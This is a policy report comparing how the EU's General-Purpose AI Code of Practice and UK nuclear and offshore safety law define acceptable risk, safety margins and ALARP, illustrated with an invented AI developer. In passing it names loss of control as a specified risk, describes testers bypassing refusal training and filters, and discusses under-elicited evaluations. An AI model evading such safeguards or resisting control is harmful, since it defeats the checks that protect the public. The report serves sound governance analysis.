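# Acceptable Risk in the EU General-Purpose AI Code and in UK Safety Law: Acceptance Criteria, Safety Margins and ALARP

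## What does it mean to call a risk acceptable, and which rules are compared here?

Acceptable risk is the amount of risk that a company, a regulator or a society will allow in return for an activity's benefits. No power station, medicine or vehicle is free of risk, so safety law needs a way to decide how much is too much. This report compares two sets of rules that decide this differently. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from 2025, covers the developers of the most advanced AI models. These developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk and may go ahead with a model only if its risks meet them. British law on nuclear sites and offshore oil and gas installations is decades older. Regulators there expect risk to be below a limit, and the law also requires companies to keep reducing it until any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth.

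### Two questions inside one word

The AI Act, the 2024 EU regulation on which the Code is based, defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Article 56 of the Act, which governs codes of practice, requires measures for managing systemic risks to take both into account.

The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. An accident with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing one person comes to 0.001 expected deaths a year. So does an accident with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year of killing a thousand people. Few people would regard these as the same risk, which is one reason the product is only a starting point. Often there are no good numbers to multiply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), AI providers may estimate likelihood and severity in numbers, words or something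 in between, for example with a risk matrix, a grid that sorts risks into bands.

Calling a risk acceptable can mean that it is below a set limit or that those responsible have done enough to reduce it, and the first can be true without the second. Suppose the owners of a family house have decided not to live with stairs on which a resident has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of breaking a bone. Their steep staircase carries a 1 in 2,000 chance, so it is within the limit. But it has no handrail, and adding one would cost £60 and halve the risk, so the owners have plainly not done enough to reduce it.

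A risk can also be too high to accept when no further precaution is worth paying for. A roofer working in a gale may already have a harness, a helmet and a colleague holding the ladder. If the chance of a fatal fall is still higher than anyone should put up with, the roofer should come down.

With only a limit, the owners of the staircase have no reason to fit the rail, and a duty to reduce risk does not by itself set a point at which the roofer should stop work. A limit stays the same until somebody changes it, whereas a duty to reduce risk automatically becomes stricter whenever a useful precaution gets cheaper. Owners who had a fair excuse for not fitting a handrail at £5,000 lose it when the price falls to £60. This is useful in a field where the technology changes quickly, but somebody has to judge what a precaution costs and what it is worth, and a company that does this for itself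 has an interest in concluding that the cost is high.

The Code relies mainly on a risk limit set by the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. UK law combines a limit with a duty to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", a test that safety engineers call ALARP.

### Which AI models the EU rules cover

A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Providers of most of these models have only light duties under the AI Act. Heavier duties fall on providers of models "with systemic risk". The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant effect on the EU market, or on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The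 risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products that others build on the model.

Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which is ten trillion trillion steps of arithmetic. The Commission can change this threshold as the technology develops.

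The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that a provider must notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning of it. The provider may then challenge the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. A model kept in-house may still fall under the Act, as Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

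Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) criticise this way of drawing the boundary in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. They compare the Act with financial regulation, where systemic risk means the breakdown of a whole system as failures pass from one institution to the next. On that view, the danger lies in how the parts interact, so the capabilities of single models are the wrong starting point for a definition. They argue that a compute threshold can miss a small model embedded deep in critical infrastructure and catch a large one that hardly anybody uses. They also see no reason why large-scale discrimination or false output should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models.

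The objection has force, and it matters here because a harm outside the definition is never assessed for acceptability, however strict the test. The definition also makes it harder to set a limit. UK safety regulators mostly deal with deaths and injuries, which they can count per person and per year, but there is no such unit for damage to fundamental rights or to "society as a whole".

### What the Act requires and what the Code adds

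artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, which reproduces the central provision, lists four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether these come from the development of the model, its release or its use. They must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay. And they must protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattack.

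The article requires providers to mitigate systemic risks but does not set how much risk may remain afterwards. The word "acceptable" does not appear in its four duties and is introduced by the Code.

Independent experts drafted the Code in consultation with companies, researchers and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last deals with systemic risk. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial web edition, gives the full text. A company that signs the Safety and Security chapter commits to adopting a Framework, a standing document that describes how it keeps the systemic risks from its models acceptable. It also commits to writing down its acceptance criteria and using them to decide whether to proceed with a model. Its commitments on safety measures and cybersecurity are also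 meant to ensure that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Four systemic risks are on every signatory's list from the start, because the Code specifies them in an appendix:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model makes it easier to carry out attacks with such weapons or materials, or makes the attacks worse, or contributes to accidents.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
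- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model helps somebody to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

The list is a minimum. Signatories must also draw up an inventory of other risks their model might pose and work out which are systemic. This partly answers the complaint by Hacker and colleagues that the law covers too few harms, but it does not address the models that the law leaves out.

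Signing the Code is voluntary. Until a harmonised standard exists, the Act allows providers to rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance, but the Code's own statement of objectives says that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of it. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and a provider that followed one would be legally presumed to meet the duties it covers. Since July 2026, under the amending regulation that EUR-Lex publishes as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Commission has been responsible for judging whether a code covers the duties in the Act. It must take "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

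A provider that does not sign the Code has the same duties under Article 55 and must show by other adequate means that it fulfils them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) suggests a gap analysis comparing the provider's measures with those in the Code, which makes the Code a reference point even for companies that reject it. The FAQ also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Signatories can withdraw at any time. The AI Office is to review the text at least every two years, and companies will then have to decide whether to sign the new version.

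### Who has signed, and since when the rules apply

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

Fewer than 21 companies decide whether a risk is acceptable under the Code, because the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few that build models with systemic risk. Most of the smaller signatories, such as Pleias or LINAGORA, are not known to train models on that scale. Companies without such a model may still sign the chapter, but the list of signatories does not show who has accepted which chapter, except in xAI's case.

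Meta declined to sign the Code, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, and was still not listed as a signatory a year later. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, are not listed either. The Commission's judgement that most of the relevant providers have signed is fair for American and European frontier companies other than Meta.

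The duties of Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them for the first year, and the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which were discussions with providers about how they assess and reduce risk. It also said that a company that had not put every measure in place straight after signing the Code would not necessarily count as having broken its commitments. The Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, took effect on 2 August 2026. Its explanation, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, plays down the change and describes the dialogues as still the tool of first choice.

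Providers have longer, until 2 August 2027, to make models they released before August 2025 comply. The Digital Omnibus delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change that date. The extra time matters less and less in practice because companies replace their leading models every few months.

### UK safety law and the safety case

British law starts from a general duty. Section 2 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and section 3 imposes a similar duty towards other people whom the work may put at risk. In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens had complained that the country had too much safety law, most of it detailed rules about particular premises and machines, and that the volume encouraged firms to leave safety to the inspectors. The 1974 Act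 is instead goal-setting, which means that it fixes the result and leaves the legally responsible company, the duty-holder, to choose the means and justify the choice. For example, where a prescriptive rule would specify the height of a guard rail, a goal-setting rule requires the employer to stop people falling, so far as is reasonably practicable, whether by a rail, a net or a different way of doing the job.

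Where a single accident could kill many people, the duty-holder must also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular installation is safe enough for a stated use. Every nuclear site licence requires the licensee to produce and assess safety cases for each stage of a plant's life, from design to decommissioning. The offshore requirement arose from the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended safety cases in 1990, regulations followed in 1992, and an operator may not now run an installation until the regulator has accepted its case. In the safety case, the duty-holder identifies what could cause a major accident, estimates how likely and how serious each accident would be, and explains why the precautions are sufficient. The case applies to one plant or platform in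 its actual condition, so the duty-holder must revise it when the installation changes. The closest counterpart in the EU Code is the Model Report, in which a provider justifies to the AI Office, before releasing a model, its judgment that the model's systemic risks are acceptable.

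## What must a provider show under the EU Code before it proceeds?

Before going ahead with a model, a provider that follows the Code writes acceptance criteria in its Framework, estimates each systemic risk, compares the estimates with the criteria and justifies the result in a Model Report. If a risk does not meet the criteria, the provider adds safeguards and starts again. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out these steps in numbered Measures, the detailed undertakings under the chapter's ten commitments.

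The example of Alder, an invented company with invented figures, shows how the steps work. Alder is some way behind the leading developers. It has one model with systemic risk on the market and is training a second, which is turning out to be good at hacking. Cyber offence is one of the four risks the Code specifies, so Alder has to assess it.

### Writing the criteria

Measure 1.1 requires the provider to describe and justify its acceptance criteria in its Framework, including its systemic risk tiers, which are levels of capability that each correspond to a level of risk. The provider must outline the safeguards it would need once a model reaches each tier. It must also forecast when it will have a model beyond the highest tier its existing models have reached. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the provider must state its assumptions and uncertainties.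 The provider must also disclose in the Framework whether outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to proceed, though the Code does not require them to.

Under Measure 4.1, a provider must define its tiers by what a model can do. It may add other criteria, such as risk estimates or the model's propensities, meaning what the model tends to do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond the level the model has reached, so a provider whose model passes the top tier must add a higher one.

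A provider may use other criteria where tiers do not suit a risk. Discrimination might be an example, since there is no obvious level of capability at which a model starts to discriminate. But the exception does not cover the four specified risks, even where they are hard to measure. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has worked examples of tiers for cyber offence, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. For harmful manipulation, it instead has a note that the developer should define a measurable tier.

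METR's cyber tier is more concrete. A model reaches it when it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Alder adopts this tier and adds tiers at one hour and forty hours. The model it already sells can solve three-hour challenges, so it has reached only the lowest tier. Alder justifies the eight-hour tier by arguing that a model at that level could do most of a skilled attacker's work in breaking into a company network.

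Alder assumes that the length of the challenges its models can manage doubles every four to seven months. Going from three hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, so Alder expects to reach the tier in roughly six to ten months.

Alder also borrows METR's safeguards for the tier. Before it develops a model that capable, it needs security that would stop most attackers from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Before it releases the model, it must check the identity of customers who want advanced cyber functions, monitor for criminal use, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and filter its inputs and outputs. METR warns that its template's safeguards may not be enough for their tiers. The Code requires only a "high-level description" of them in the Framework, so the detailed evidence that they work has to come later.

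The provider must confirm its Framework, which means getting it approved under the company's own governance rules, within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release. It may update the Framework as long as it records how and why in a changelog and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. If Alder relaxed its cyber criteria a month before release, it would have to tell the AI Office, but the Measures do not expressly ban the change. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, therefore overstates the protection when it says that having criteria in advance is critical because providers then cannot adjust their tolerance for risk when a release is near.

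### Estimating the risk

Assessment begins while the model is still in training. Measure 1.2 requires lighter tests, which can be automated, at trigger points that the provider chooses and justifies. Alder runs them each time the total computation used in training doubles. At one of these points, the new model completes five-hour challenges. Alder can foresee that the finished model will be close to the eight-hour tier, so it puts the stronger security in place before it continues training.

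The provider must carry out the full assessment at least before release. The tests must be at least state of the art, and the testers must draw out the model's abilities as well as the relevant attackers could. Alder's testers give the model hacking tools and plenty of computing time, and with these it reaches 50% reliability on challenges of six and a half hours.

Estimating risk takes more than a test score, because risk also depends on how many people would misuse the model, what they would attack and how well the victims could defend themselves. Measure 3.4 requires the provider to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. The Code's examples include a single word such as "moderate", a risk-matrix entry that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros.

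Alder estimates its risk in numbers. It puts the chance that its model, without safeguards, will enable a very damaging attack at 2% to 4% a year, and the cost of such an attack at €1 billion to €5 billion. Multiplying the two low figures and the two high ones gives an expected loss of €20 million to €200 million a year. A competitor with an identical model and the same evidence could describe the risk only as "moderate" and also comply with Measure 3.4.

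There are good reasons for this freedom. Nobody has a long record of AI-enabled attacks from which to calculate frequencies, and a figure such as 2% can make a provider seem to know more than it does. The provider must still use state-of-the-art estimation methods, so it cannot simply guess. But the AI Office will find it hard to compare providers that express their risks in different ways, and a provider can easily call a higher risk "moderate" when a release depends on it.

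### Deciding whether to proceed

The provider next applies its criteria, with a safety margin to allow for error and change. Alder has chosen a margin of a quarter, so it treats the eight-hour tier as reached at six hours. The new model, at six and a half hours, therefore counts as having reached the tier.

The Code lets the provider decide what follows from reaching a tier, so reaching this one does not in itself make the risk unacceptable. Under its Framework, Alder may release a model at this tier if the safeguards work and the remaining chance of a billion-euro attack is below 0.5% a year.

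Under Measure 4.2, a provider may proceed with the development, marketing or use of a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. "Use" includes the provider's own use, so the test would still apply if Alder kept the model in-house. If the risks are not acceptable, or the provider can foresee that they soon will not be, it must correct this before proceeding. It must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then repeat the assessment, starting with identifying the risks.

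Alder fails at its first attempt. It has trained the model to refuse harmful requests and has installed filters, but its testers bypass both within a week. Alder puts the remaining risk at 1% to 1.5% a year. It postpones the release, restricts the advanced cyber functions to customers whose identity it has checked, and sets up monitoring. Its second estimate is 0.1% to 0.4% a year. Even the upper figure is below 0.5%, so Alder finds the cyber risk acceptable. Before it can go ahead, it must reach the same conclusion about every other systemic risk it has identified and about the overall risk from the model.

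### Explaining the decision to the AI Office

Measure 7.2 requires the provider's Model Report to contain a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The provider must also describe in the report how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision. Measure 7.3 requires supporting evidence, including the results of the relevant tests, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards.

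The provider must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. This is one of the most useful requirements in the Code, because the company has to write down what would prove it wrong before it has a product to defend. Alder states that its justification would no longer hold if somebody published a reliable way round its filters, or if new software tools raised the model's performance above ten hours.

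Eight weeks after the release, a researcher publishes a way around the filters. Under Measure 7.6, Alder must now reassess the risk and update its report within a reasonable time. The same duty applies after a serious incident or near miss, even one involving another company's similar model. It also applies when there is a material change in what the model can do or how people use it, or when better test methods cast doubt on the original results. If the provider itself changes the model in a way that requires an updated report, it must finish the new assessment before it releases the change.

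A provider must update the report for each of its most capable models on the market at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (the tools and access it has) have not changed, if the provider will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies for the lighter treatment of similar models described below.

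Measure 7.7 requires the provider to give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. The provider may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith and the provider supplies an interim version without delay. The interim version must include the justification under Measure 7.2 but need not include the test results.

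A provider does not need the AI Office to approve its report before releasing a model. Alder could release its model with an interim report and send the full evidence three weeks later. An offshore operator in the UK, by contrast, has to wait for the regulator to accept its safety case before operating. The AI Office can ask questions and use its enforcement powers after the release, but by then people are already using the model.

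### No number, no sum and no benefits

The Code sets no numerical limit on risk. Alder had to justify its choice of 0.5% a year, but the Code gives the AI Office no figure to compare it with. If Alder had chosen 5%, the model's risk of 2% to 4% would have been under the limit without any safeguards. *Bounding the Black Box*, a 2026 paper on certifying AI systems, argues that no major AI regulatory framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms or explains how to verify that a system meets the limit. This is largely true of the Code. Its tiers must be measurable, but they measure capability, and each provider decides how much harm a given capability implies and how much of that harm to accept.

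The Code also requires a judgement about overall systemic risk but gives no method for making it. Suppose Alder's four specified risks each have a probability just under 0.5% a year. If they are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is about 2% a year, four times Alder's limit for each. Alder has to decide whether that is acceptable and explain why. The risks may also make each other worse. For instance, a model that is good at manipulation could help hackers trick employees into revealing their passwords. A company that has described one risk as "moderate" and another as "unlikely" can't calculate a combined probability from those descriptions.

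The test also leaves out benefits. Alder's model could help companies find and repair weaknesses in their own software, but Measures 4.1 and 4.2 do not provide for weighing this against the risk of attacks. Benefits appear only in a recital, an introductory paragraph that guides interpretation. It encourages safeguards that preserve useful capabilities, such as those for biomedical research. One reason to leave benefits out of the test is that a company could otherwise justify almost any risk by promising great benefits. But leaving them out means that a trivial product and a valuable medical tool face the same test, and either may carry as much risk as the provider's criteria allow.

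### Is there a duty to go beyond acceptable?

After its second round, Alder's remaining cyber risk is an expected loss of €1 million to €20 million a year. Suppose a further check on customers would cost €200,000 a year and halve the risk. It would prevent €0.5 million to €10 million a year in expected damage, so it would be well worth the cost. But Alder has already met its criterion, and the Code does not explicitly require a provider to reduce a risk further once it is acceptable.

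One could try to find such a duty in the word "appropriate", since Measure 5.1 requires appropriate safety mitigations. Inference Magazine, in *The uphill battle to "mitigate the risks"*, counted 107 uses of the word in the safety section of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published that March, and asked who would decide what it meant. The final text has a glossary with three relevant definitions:

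- **Appropriate:** suitable and necessary for the intended purpose of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.
- **Best practice:** the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best available at a given time.
- **State of the art:** the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice.

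On a narrow reading, Alder can leave out the extra check. The Code's stated purpose for safety mitigations is to ensure that the risks are acceptable. Alder's risks already are, so the check is no longer "necessary".

The first recital supports a stricter view. It recognises that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless the provider can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk by less advanced means. A risk of up to 0.4% a year is small, but Alder has not ruled it out. If the check were part of the state of the art, the AI Office could argue that Alder should adopt it. Another recital calls for the whole chapter to be read in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

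The narrow reading fits the wording of the commitments better, and the word "often" qualifies the first recital. Even the stricter reading does not amount to the UK test, because it depends on what the best companies and researchers can do, not on what a measure costs or how much risk it removes. It might therefore not require a cheap and effective precaution that none of them uses.

The Code also sets a higher standard for measuring risk than for limiting it. Providers must use at least state-of-the-art methods to test models, work out how harm might occur, and estimate its probability and severity. The tiers and safeguards need only be "appropriate", although the Framework that contains them must be state of the art as a whole.

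The recital on the precautionary principle covers risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from the scientific data. The only step it sets out on the basis of that principle is that providers should extrapolate current trends when they identify risks. It does not require them to treat an uncertain risk as unacceptable.

The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter did not regard the text as complete. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they mention difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, and call on the AI Office to keep adding guidance on how to comply. The Code is to be read together with that guidance, so the AI Office could settle some of these questions without rewriting the Code.

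### The easier route for similar models

A provider can skip some of this work if a new model is no more dangerous than one already in use. Appendix 2 calls the existing model a "safe reference model" and the new one a "similarly safe or safer model". The provider compares the models risk by risk, so a new model may qualify for cyber offence but not for manipulation.

A reference model must meet three conditions:

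- It was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
- The provider knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the provider's own models, and for others if the provider has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters.
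- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its systemic risks are unacceptable.

The provider must then show that the new model creates no materially different way for the harm to occur, that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and that no known difference between the two models is likely to increase the risk materially. The provider may disregard small increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk, and it must allow a wide enough safety margin for errors in the comparison.

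If Alder later made a smaller and cheaper version of its model, it could probably use this route. It would not have to get independent external evaluators to test the new version or give outside researchers free access to it after release. It would still have to explain in the Model Report how both models meet the conditions. If the reference model later lost its status, Alder would have six months to find another or do the work it had skipped.

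The first condition lets a model from before July 2025 serve as a safety benchmark even though nobody has assessed it under the Code. The argument for this is that a new model adds little danger if people can already use an equally capable one. But a clean record over a year or two is weak evidence about the risk of rare catastrophes, and any error in judging the old model carries over to the assessment of the new one.

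The limit on capability contains this problem. The drafters' statement lists OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models of the time, and a model that does no better than these is far behind today's best. But newer models can also become references once they have passed the full assessment. The appendix does not expressly bar a model from serving as a reference if it relied on an earlier reference itself, so a series of small increases could add up to a large one.

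The route was narrower in the third draft, which required the new model to derive directly from the reference model, for example by fine-tuning or compression, and the reference model to have met the Code's acceptance criteria. The drafters warned that defining similar models too broadly could open "a big loop-hole" and asked for critical feedback. The final version no longer requires the new model to derive directly from the reference model, and it admits the older models.

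### How the test changed before publication

The acceptance test itself also changed between March and July 2025.

| | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Tier that every set must include | One at which the risk is unacceptable, particularly without safeguards | One that the model has not reached |
| Basis for tiers | Capabilities, propensities, harmful outcomes, scenarios or estimates of risk | Capabilities, with other measures as optional additions |
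| Outside reference for the criteria | Best practice endorsed by recognised international bodies, or AI Office guidance where available | No such requirement in the Measure |
| Estimates for the specified risks | Best efforts to use quantitative indicators | Numbers, words or a mixture |
| Role of the criteria in the commitment on proceeding | The comparison with them informs the decision | The provider bases its decision on the result |
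| Aim of safety mitigations | Acceptable risk, and further reduction "as appropriate" | Acceptable risk |

The law firm Paul, Weiss observed in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* that the final version had less detail on Frameworks and relied more on general principles. It found this unclear and thought the industry might clarify it by developing its own consensus. To make companies comparable, the second draft had required all signatories to use tiers on a common fixed scale, but the drafters removed this requirement in March because it conflicted with the freedom to define tiers in different ways.

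Some of the changes strengthened the test. The commitment now ties the decision to the result, and tiers based on capability can give a warning before any harm occurs. But the March wording required each provider to name a level at which it would consider a specified risk unacceptable, at least without safeguards, whereas the final wording lets a provider meet the requirement by setting a distant tier and describing the safeguards it would add there.

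The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* included the words on further reduction in its commitment on safety mitigations. "As appropriate" would have given providers wide discretion. Alder would still have had to consider whether to spend the €200,000 on an extra check, whereas the final commitment allows it to stop at 0.4%.

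## What is the safety margin, and how large must it be?

The Code sets no figure for the safety margin. Measure 4.1 requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and to take account of possible changes in the risk after the assessment, errors in the assessment, and failures of the safeguards. The provider decides how much to allow for each. In the branches of engineering that developed safety margins, a regulator often sets the figure and the company must show by testing that its product meets it.

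### Margins in engineering

A safety factor is usually the ratio between the load a structure can bear and the load it is expected to carry. A shelf that can hold 60 kg and carries 20 kg has a safety factor of 3. According to Hansson's *Safety Factors*, engineers use the extra strength to cover higher loads or worse materials than they foresaw, faulty theories of how a part fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. They can measure how much loads and materials vary, but the rest is ignorance, which they cannot measure by testing more samples of steel.

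EASA's *CS 25.301 Loads* (2016), part of the European rules for large aircraft, defines the limit load as the highest load expected in service. The structure must bear this load without harmful permanent deformation, and must bear 1.5 times as much for at least three seconds without failing. If the worst expected manoeuvre puts 100 tonnes on a wing, the wing must hold 150. This margin covers the error that remains after careful work, so the manufacturer must still check its load calculations against measurements in flight unless it can show that its methods are reliable. It must also test the structure, unless experience has shown that calculation is good enough for that kind of design. If measurements and calculations disagree, EASA expects the manufacturer to look for the fault in its analysis instead of applying a blanket correction.

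The factor of 1.5 works because engineers know the loads, have tested the materials and can study past failures. They can also adjust a factor when they have better information. The *Safety Factors IEC 61400-1 ed. 4 background document*, which explains the factors in a wind turbine standard, derives strength values from test results and gives a basis for changing the load factors when the loads at a site are better known. In American aircraft rules, by contrast, eCFR's *§ 23.2265 Special factors of safety* requires a special factor for any part whose critical design value is uncertain, or that is likely to deteriorate before its normal replacement.

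AI providers have much less data to go on, but other fields have set numerical margins despite a lack of data. In 1954 two toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration proposed setting safe daily intakes of food additives at one hundredth of a dose that did not harm animals. Toxicologists now often explain the figure as a factor of ten for differences between animals and people and another ten for differences among people. It is a rough convention, but a company can't choose a smaller factor because its product is late. Doorn and Hansson (2011) argue in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* that safety factors are indispensable for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

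Nuclear engineers use "margin" for more than one gap. Suppose a barrier fails at 1,400 degrees, the regulator's limit is 1,200, and the operator calculates that the worst accident it must plan for would reach 1,050. The 200 degrees between the limit and failure are a margin, and so are the 150 degrees between the calculation and the limit. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Definition of Generalized Concepts of Safety Margins* (2005) calls safety margin "a fuzzy term" for this reason. It also warns that one cannot simply add up margins measured in different units, such as degrees, amounts of radioactive material and doses. The Code's margin corresponds to the 150 degrees between the calculation and the limit. Whether there is also a margin like the 200 degrees between the limit and failure depends on how cautiously the provider has set its tiers.

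Nuclear operators also build caution into the assumptions behind the calculation. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from the UK's nuclear regulator, says that the analysis of a fault should assume the worst single failure in the safety equipment, the worst permitted combination of equipment out of service, and the least favourable starting conditions. The operator should also show that there is no "cliff edge", where a small change in conditions causes a disproportionate rise in harm. For example, water 10 cm below the top of a sea wall does no damage, but water 10 cm above it may flood every backup generator on the site. A 10 cm margin may be dangerously small for that wall, even if it would be ample for one that leaks gradually.

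Too much caution can distort a risk estimate. If four engineers in turn double an estimate to be safe, the final figure is sixteen times too high. *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases*, a UK nuclear industry guide from the Safety Directors' Forum, tells analysts to watch for this effect. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) therefore wants realistic best estimates, where practicable, when an operator compares its overall risk with ONR's numerical levels. UK law also favours safety at a different step, when the cost of a precaution is weighed against the risk it would remove. Under the rule of gross disproportion, the operator must take the precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to that reduction in risk.

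### Growth in the risk after the assessment

The Code's example of a changing risk is a model that becomes more capable after its assessment. A provider may train a released model further, connect it to new tools or let it use more computing time on each task. Six months, the normal interval between Model Report updates, is a sensible minimum period for the margin to cover.

The best figures on growth in AI capability are for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures the length of hacking task, in human expert time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over six months, the first estimate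 implies growth of about 70% and the second about 140%. A provider that had based its safety margin on the best public estimate in November would have allowed for half the growth implied by the February estimate.

Alder, the invented company from the previous section, treats its eight-hour cyber tier as reached at six hours. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, growth from six hours to eight takes just under two months. To cover six months of growth, Alder would have to treat the tier as reached at about 3.3 hours, barely above the level of the model it already sells.

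This comparison is harsh on Alder, because AISI's trend runs across successive models, and a released model that nobody retrains will improve more slowly than that. The trend applies more directly to a model still in training, or to one that the company keeps improving while using it in-house. Even for those models, the trend may underestimate growth. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 significantly outperformed it, and could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of faster growth.

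AISI could not measure the jump precisely either. The longest task in its set takes an expert 12 hours, and both models succeeded at the longest tasks nearly every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes). ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that without the limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon. A provider in this position cannot state a margin below a higher tier, because its test no longer shows how far the model is from that tier.

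### Errors in the assessment

The Code names two kinds of error in assessment: under-elicitation, where tests fail to draw out a model's full ability, and the inaccuracy of similar past assessments. AISI's estimate of the doubling time halved within three months, which is a good example of the second. Researchers have studied under-elicitation more, and their estimates of its size differ greatly.

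One cause is limited computing time. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular found that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. About 8% of AISI's own cyber tasks were solved only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%.

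More computing time does not improve results on every test. On HealthBench, a medical test, all models stopped improving within the standard budget, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Extra time helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program to see whether it works. This is a reason for a larger allowance in cyber offence than in tests of medical knowledge. But the HealthBench plateau does not prove that the models could do no better. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the paper behind these results, used one simple set-up throughout and treats its results as a conservative lower bound. It mentions a poor match between set-up and task as one possible explanation for the plateau.

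A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared scaffolds on a test of general assistant tasks. For one model, the choice of scaffold alone changed accuracy by up to 28 percentage points. The most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder tasks, although Starace had predicted before the experiment that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. A provider therefore cannot assume that error from the choice of scaffold will shrink as its models improve.

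*ClawsBench (2026)* reports a still larger effect in simulated office work. Models completed 0 to 8% of tasks without added instructions and 39 to 63% with them. Much of this gain comes from a very poor starting point, because 39 to 65% of the runs without added instructions ended within three steps. A competent tester would notice this, so the result illustrates the risk of careless testing more than it measures what careful testers miss.

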